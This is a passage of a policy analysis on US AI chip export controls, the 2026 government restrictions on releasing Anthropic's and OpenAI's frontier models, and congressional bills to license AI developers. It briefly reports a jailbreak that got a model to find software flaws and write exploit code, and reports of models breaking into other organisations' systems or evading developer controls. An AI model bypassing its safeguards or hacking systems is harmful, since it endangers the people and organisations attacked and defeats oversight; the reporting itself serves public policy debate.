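The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian data centre company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same country can receive without one. This restores much of the advantage that the diffusion rule gave American companies, without its 7 percent limit.

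The rules draw a similar distinction between chip designers. Contract manufacturers must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless an approved or authorised company designed it, and the November rule gives other designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The rules aim to catch companies acting for Chinese buyers, but they also mean that a legitimate newcomer must prove more than a designer that is already approved or authorised.

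### Who decides, and who can object

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) signs the licences, and the Defense, State and Energy Departments review applications. As with encryption, BIS does not always make the decision itself. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This disclosure was unusual, and it leaves companies unsure which department to persuade.

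The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes its general rules, but the 2018 statute keeps its decisions on individual licences confidential, so case-by-case approval gives outsiders nothing to compare. The diffusion rule would have let anyone see when a country was close to its limit. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included a table for tracking how much of its quota each country had used. BIS was also to publish the names of trusted companies.

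The public also has little say before a rule takes effect, because the 2018 statute exempts export rules from the usual requirement to consult first. BIS issued the H200 rule as final without inviting comments. It is taking comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027, two months after companies had to start obeying it. The docket for the diffusion rule lists 67 comments, all made after the rule took effect (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

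A refused applicant can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, whose decision is final. The statute rules out ordinary court review, much as the encryption rules did in 1996. Testing laboratories have even less protection, since BIS can disqualify one "at any time and for any reason".

### Nvidia and Congress

In 2025 Nvidia lobbied Congress against the Gain AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China. With White House support, Nvidia got the measure removed from the annual defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, the measure's sponsor, says the company spent $5 million on the campaign. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, supported the measure, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers.

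This comes closer to corrosive capture than anything in the history of the diffusion rule. Nvidia acted deliberately and got what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss's first condition is harder to meet, because officials maintained that sales to China served national security by keeping customers dependent on American technology. Those who reject that argument can reasonably call the outcome capture, while those who accept it will see a company successfully lobbying a White House that already agreed with it.

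Nvidia's position had weakened by December 2026. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, was involved in smuggling chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. In his prepared statement to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang maintained that the company had not knowingly sold to companies that diverted its chips (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to know "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

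On the day of the hearing the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cleared three chip bills for inclusion in the new defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their contents:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
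- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

All three were in the House's final version of the defence bill by 9 December, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass the bill within days. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

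The 30-day provision would shift power most directly, because legislators could overrule BIS on a single licence. Tracking would also give Nvidia, which has been accused of failing to notice where its chips went, a new role in policing its customers. On 30 November the company announced that foreign firms specialising in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

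### Effects so far

Few H200s have been sold to China, despite American permission. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that even before BIS released the January rule, the White House adviser David Sacks had said China was rejecting the chip. Faisal reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200 and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Beijing can also block sales, and it may prefer that Chinese companies buy from Huawei.

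The evidence on whether the controls have held back Chinese laboratories is mixed. Smuggling and the rental of chips abroad suggest that the laboratories are short of advanced chips, and DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that chip embargoes were a bigger problem than money. But the company then trained a strong model on chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 rule. China might have built up its own chip industry even without the controls, so it is hard to know how much they sped up that effort.

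Universities in the United States need no export licence to buy chips at home. Under the diffusion rule, a Brazilian university could have ordered 100 advanced chips directly from the maker with a simple certificate. In November 2026, BIS removed most of the exceptions that rule had created, and the only one Morrison Foerster mentions as surviving is for chip manufacturing. The Brazilian university now appears to need a licence for the same order, while an American company's data centre in São Paulo does not.

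## The White House and the release of AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the law behind its chip controls to two finished AI models, and their developer switched them off for everyone within hours. Two weeks later another developer released its newest model only to customers whose names it had shared with the government. President Trump had just signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

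### Anthropic's list

A company was the first to restrict access to a model. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could exploit such flaws, so Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

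The announcement unsettled an administration that had spent its first year removing rules on AI. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested approving models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

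### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, with the heads of leading technology companies present, but the White House cancelled the signing at the last minute. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the delay to doubts among the president and his advisers and to opposition from technology executives. The draft had given the government up to 90 days to examine a model. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30.

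The length of the review matters because a leading model may stay ahead of its rivals for only a few months. If a developer expects a four-month lead, a 90-day review takes 75 percent of it, a 30-day review 25 percent and a 14-day review about 12 percent.

David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, made sure the order did not create a licensing system. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that he wanted to avoid "regulatory capture" involving the biggest laboratories. Presumably he feared these laboratories would shape a licensing system that smaller developers could not cope with.

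Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

1. ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model", which the NSA's director would decide with the help of a classified test of hacking ability;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
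3. work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days would end when trusted partners got the model, so the public might wait longer. The order did not define "trusted partner."

It also stated that nothing in its section on model releases authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applied only to that section, and another clause left every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export law against a model, and did so ten days later.

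### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS require a licence from a single company without first publishing a rule. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for Americans too.

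Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The 2018 export control statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That risk was the stated reason for the controls, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter "did not provide specific details" of the concern.

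Amazon researchers had prompted the controls by finding a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks called the result comparable to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, and later reported that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could write the same exploit code.

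Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it described the comparison in detail and named the models, so others could check it. If Anthropic was right, the controls did little to reduce the danger, since anyone could still use the other models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, that informal approval protected Anthropic for three days.

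### Was it an export?

Export lawyers doubted that the law covered remote use, because a customer of Anthropic sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never receives the model. The letter contradicted BIS's earlier advice that remote use was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies had widely relied on that advice. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

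Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares access to a model with access to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program does not count as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why letting the same person put questions to a model should count as one.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government's position was at least plausible. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone attack a computer system. But on this theory the government could justify banning every foreign user only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they worked.

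Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability, what Anthropic had to do to restore access and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

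Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the controls. The government withdrew them a week later. It had likewise replaced the encryption rules twice while Bernstein was challenging them.

### The terms of return

Lutnick first relaxed the controls on 26 June, when he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100, all in the United States. European officials and other allies were frustrated that their access depended on Washington. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, although that version had stronger safeguards.

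On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. His letter recorded three commitments by the company, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for government research. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter blocked harmless programming requests more often too.

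Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define either condition, and the letter provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. In 1996, encryption companies had also won permission to export by making promises, but the government had announced those terms to the whole industry. Anthropic negotiated its terms privately, and the exact wording of its commitments has not been disclosed.

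### GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

OpenAI had a new model ready on the day that Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners, and that the company shared their names with officials. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks. It objected to making this process "the long-term default", arguing that developers, security teams and foreign partners would go without the best tools.

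On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The limited preview had lasted 12 days.

Later in July, CNBC reported that officials would also take over choosing early users. Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would approve partners for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had previously chosen their own, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how much of the plan was carried out. In October, Anthropic invited security professionals to apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, so the company apparently still made some of these decisions.

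### The August framework and the September accord

The framework required by the June order was nearly finished in early August. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director arranged to show a draft to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The administration reportedly completed the framework that month but declined to publish it. Large developers could comment on rules that smaller ones and the public had not seen.

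By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The six companies agreed to monitor what their models could do, give safety staff enough authority to stop models from hacking, accept outside audits and have a board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

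A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work in October and told the laboratories to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

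| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

The commitments remain voluntary. The companies have no deadline for completing the audits, and each will hire its own auditor, who will depend on the company for the fee.

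### Is this licensing?

The case that it is comes from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The centre, a liberal think tank, argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do. Its argument has four premises:

1. The government determines the standards that a new model must meet.
2. It determines who may use the model early.
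3. It determines when the company may release the model to the public.
4. It can punish a company that refuses a request, and its treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to the others.

The think tank accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. It objects that officials acted in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

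The White House denies that it approves releases. An official told CNBC that companies deal with the government voluntarily and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to Quartz.

That reply is wrong about Anthropic, which needed a licence in the ordinary legal sense from 12 to 30 June. On 26 June Lutnick approved the release of Mythos 5 to certain partners, writing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for them to use it.

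The White House is formally right about GPT-5.6, because no law required OpenAI to wait. Whether OpenAI felt free to refuse depends on the fourth premise, and the evidence for that is circumstantial. OpenAI did not mention a threat, and it had already chosen to restrict a cybersecurity model to selected users. But officials say they asked Anthropic to pause its release before they sent the letter. By their account, Anthropic refused and lost both models for at least two weeks, while OpenAI agreed and could release its model widely after 12 days. Other developers could conclude that refusing such a request is riskier than agreeing to it.

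The first premise has the least support. Under the June order, the classified test determines which models are covered, not which are safe enough to release. The framework may contain a pass mark, but outsiders can't check because it is unpublished.

On balance, the government licensed Anthropic's models by law and GPT-5.6 by informal pressure. There is less evidence that it has done this for every frontier model since July. In December, though, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described approval before release as the administration's current approach, which a new Senate bill would make a legal requirement.

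### Secret criteria and private lists

The export controls and the voluntary review gave power to different officials:

| | Export controls, June 2026 | Voluntary review |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The Commerce Secretary, who named two models | The NSA's director, using a classified test |
| Who decides a case | The Commerce Secretary | Formally the developer, after talks with officials |
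| Who gets through | Listed American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Trusted partners |
| What the public can see | Little, though reporters obtained letters | The order, but not the test or the framework |
| How to contest a decision | No appeal in the letters; a customer sued | No known appeal |

A test of hacking ability measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does. But a developer can calculate a training run's FLOP before starting it, whereas it can't run a classified test itself. It has to ask the government about a model it may already have spent a great deal of money building. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they also decide how much a developer learns. Encryption exporters faced a similar problem when the reasons for a refusal were classified. Secrecy does have a purpose, because the details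 of the test could show attackers which skills the government fears most.

There is less reason to keep the standard for trusted partners secret. Semafor reported that officials worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. A foreign company that wants access cannot find out which links would disqualify it. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it if it did.

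CSIS criticised the order for giving the White House chief of staff a role in the section on covered models, which it took as a sign that politics would outweigh technical expertise. The order does leave the decision about which models are covered to the NSA, which has plenty of expertise. But in June the Commerce Secretary, who had only a consulting role under the order, used a different law to take the most drastic action.

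The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The review is voluntary, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA about its model can decline to take part, but it then risks an export control letter. Anthropic's customers had even less say than the company, since they received no notice of the controls and took no part in the talks that ended them.

### What large developers gained, and what Anthropic lost

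The largest developers, as a group, had unusual access to the White House. Officials briefed three of them before the order, invited at least four to see the draft framework, and negotiated the accord and its deadlines with six. Smaller competitors had no comparable opportunity to influence the rules.

The clearest sign of influence is the cut from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes that Politico called it the industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight. Technology executives wanted a lighter order and got one, which largely meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement of deliberate and effective action. Harm to the public is harder to show, because nobody has established that officials would find dangers in 90 days that they would miss in 30. CSIS thought the change was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and others worried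 about slowing innovation. Corrosive capture is possible, but there is not enough evidence to establish it.

Large developers may also gain an advantage from the resources that cooperation requires. Anthropic could promise government researchers staff and a significant amount of compute, but a start-up might have neither to spare. This advantage seems incidental, since Anthropic made its offer while trying to get its own models back.

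Anthropic's losses were commercial. The controls came three days after it launched its new models and weeks after it filed confidentially to go public. Its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Rivals kept selling models that Anthropic said could do what Amazon had reported, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them.

Some people suspected that the June controls were retaliation, but the motive is not clear from the public record. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. On the other hand, the warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and supplied its computing power, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate. Sacks described the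 controls as a reluctant last resort.

The episode suggests that the big developers do not fully control the process. They were able to soften the order before Trump signed it, but that influence did not protect one of the most valuable developers from a letter sent on a Friday evening. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided there were safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

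### A comparison with encryption

The NSA's informal power over encryption exports also depended on private talks with companies before they applied for anything. AI developers now show officials their models before release, and like those companies, they have reason to avoid criticising people whose approval they will need again.

But encryption companies worked under published regulations, however vague, and the licence requirement applied to all of them, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to one company. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish the technical characteristics that concern it, so that every developer would know what to expect.

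The NSA also wanted exported encryption to be weak enough to break, whereas officials in 2026 asked for stronger safeguards. Once a company had sold an encryption program abroad, the government could not get it back. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a frontier model usually stays on its developer's servers while people around the world use it. The government can therefore cut off a model after its release, but not if anyone can download it.

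R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's control over access to its models served as a chokepoint, but a crude one, because the company could not separate foreign users from American ones. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 along with everyone else, whereas the encryption rules had let them use any cipher at home.

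## Proposals to license AI developers by law, 2023 to 2026

In 2026, officials used export law and informal pressure to control the release of AI models because Congress had never required developers to get permission. The best-known proposal for such a requirement came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 16 May 2023, he suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke the licence of a company that broke the agency's safety standards.

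### The 2023 debate

Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out the academic case that July in a paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons why ordinary law, which mostly responds to harm after the fact, might not be enough:

- dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting them;
- developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model after its release;
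- models spread quickly, because people can copy, steal or reproduce them.

The paper proposed safety standards, requirements that companies report to regulators what they were building, and means of enforcement, the strictest of which was licensing. Several of its two dozen authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and it acknowledged that companies might capture the regulator.

Others thought capture was the purpose of licensing. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of Google Brain, said in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose from a licence that made this difficult.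 Both sides therefore had commercial reasons for their views, though they may have held them sincerely.

OpenAI's later conduct fits poorly with the accusation that it wanted licensing as protection from rivals. In May 2023 it proposed exempting projects below a high capability threshold from licences and audits. Two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. OpenAI had more rivals by then, so protection would have been more useful to it than in 2023. A cynic could answer that OpenAI risked nothing by making the 2023 request, since Congress was unlikely to act on it.

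The federal government also came to worry about overregulation and opposed state laws on frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Some legislators kept trying to regulate developers. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024, which would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, exempted start-ups with "less potent models" and created a public computing cluster for researchers (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost instead of the risk they posed. State bills then put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of this kind that California, New York and Illinois have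 since passed. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the Energy Department test advanced systems, which developers could not sell until they met the bill's safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

### Would licensing protect incumbents?

The argument that it would has three premises:

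1. A licence costs about the same whatever the size of the firm, so it weighs most on small ones.
2. The companies understand their models better than any regulator does, so the regulator will depend on them.
3. Large companies help to draft the rules and will draft them to suit themselves.

If all three hold, the argument concludes, licensing will shield large companies from competition at the public's expense.

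The usual reply to the first premise is to exempt smaller developers by setting a threshold. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended the bill by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Under the version introduced in July 2026, a developer needed an annual audit only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, among other conditions. If the audit and related paperwork cost $2 million a year, they would take 0.6 percent of the AI budget of a developer just over that line, and 0.06 percent for one that had spent $10 billion. The smaller developer's share is ten times as large, but it is unlikely to decide whether the firm survives. Thresholds help less with delay. A challenger would come under the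 rules at about the time it becomes a serious rival, and a month's wait for approval may hurt it more than an established company with other products to sell.

The second premise is largely true today but may not stay true. In the 1990s the NSA knew more about encryption than the companies it reviewed, but that expertise didn't make its decisions disinterested. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), assessing a federal blueprint from OpenAI, warned that a testing requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed. If the office lacked the staff to examine every frontier release, it would have to hold models back or rely on the companies' own safety claims.

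The best evidence for the third premise appeared in October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would also override some state laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic said the draft contained policies it had advocated since June.

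This was certainly an attempt to influence the law, but Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that policy moved. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion were already in the July FRONTIER bill and in California law, so their presence in other bills isn't evidence of Anthropic's influence. Since October, Congress's main proposals have become stricter than the company's draft. Ng and LeCun had predicted that leading developers would seek heavy licensing that would shut others out, but this draft mainly limited the government's power over the leading developers themselves. For anyone worried about capture, overly weak rules now look like a greater danger than overly heavy ones.

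### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in summer 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three proposals now dominate the debate. The FRONTIER Act began in June as part of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December (Targeted News Service). Maloy is now the only Republican behind any of the three proposals. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act the day after the SAFE AI Act draft was released (Targeted News Service).

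All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before every release | Yes | No, but the Commerce Secretary could block a release | No, but the government could block dangerous models |
| Safety standards | Conditions for approval | Binding standards set by the government | No binding federal standards |
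| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |

The MONITOR Act would use independent verification organisations, which are private bodies the government approves to audit AI developers, but the government would decide whether a model can be released. Who suffers when the regulator is slow depends on whether a developer needs approval before release. If it does, delay keeps the model off the market, unless the law treats silence as consent. If the government instead has to issue an order to stop a release, the model stays on the market during the delay.

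Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them. CAISI could also require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these requirements would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. No other proposal comes as close to letting officials impose a moratorium on privately funded research. An official who could set the permitted rate of progress for every leading company would also have more influence over competition among them than any licensing officer discussed so far, because a uniform limit tends to preserve the companies' ranking at the time it begins.

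Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. OpenAI's blueprint had treated liability as a single principle, and the Institute for Security and Technology considered it the hardest part to turn into a workable rule.

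#### Publication, appeals and payment

One such regime, proposed in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, including the results of their risk assessments. They could black out trade secrets and security details if they explained why and sent the government a complete copy. Accident reports would stay confidential, and Congress would receive an anonymised summary once a year. These rules would make more information public than the health department released about the pathogen experiments it reviewed, and far more than the White House has disclosed about its unpublished framework. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework leaves even the range of covered models unclear.

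Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days provisionally and 90 days under a final order. The developer would get a quick appeal hearing at which the government had to prove its case, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger passed. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received its letter in June. The SAFE AI sponsors have also promised "due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A hearing helps less under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, since a company's model may no longer be worth much if the company wins its appeal after four months.

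The July bill made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported that Anthropic's draft would similarly make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. A single agency is easier to hold to account. But the Commerce Department also sent the June letter, so the protection would come from the procedure rather than the choice of agency.

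Developers would pay for most of the July system through registration fees and by hiring auditors. The SAFE AI draft depends more on government staff, who would need funding from either appropriations or an industry levy.

The treatment of state law changed most between July and December. The July bill would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful overall. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports asked senators to make federal law a minimum and to let the government, not the companies, set the standards. None of the December proposals would displace stronger state laws. Companies can therefore expect to deal with several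 regulators, which is again easier for those with large legal departments, but no single agency could decide alone how little protection the public gets.

### What the July thresholds covered

The July text sorted developers into three tiers, with money counted over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Who was in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each model released; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
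| Large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed verification organisation |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft did not count a developer with revenue of $50 million or less as a frontier developer. The revenue threshold for large developers was $500 million a year (ArcaMax). A well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could therefore have trained the most powerful model in the world without any duties under that draft. The July bill closed much of this gap by dropping the revenue test for the lowest tier, but the upper tiers still required both revenue and spending. A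 laboratory that had spent $15 billion and sold $40 million of products would have stayed in the lowest tier. If it did not release its models, it would have had no release to report on and few duties to the government beyond reporting serious incidents.

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as training gets cheaper. On chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost $56 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run costs $28 million after two years, $14 million after four and $7 million after six. A start-up could then afford to cross the threshold with a model far behind the frontier, and it would face the same maximum penalty as the largest company, $1 million per day of violation. If it filed an incident report ten days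 late, the penalty could reach $10 million, compared with $7 million for the training run.

Better training methods have the opposite effect. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year, matching a model trained today with 10^26 operations will take only 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. That is an eighth of the threshold, so the new model would not be covered. The same threshold can therefore cover obsolete models while missing dangerous ones.

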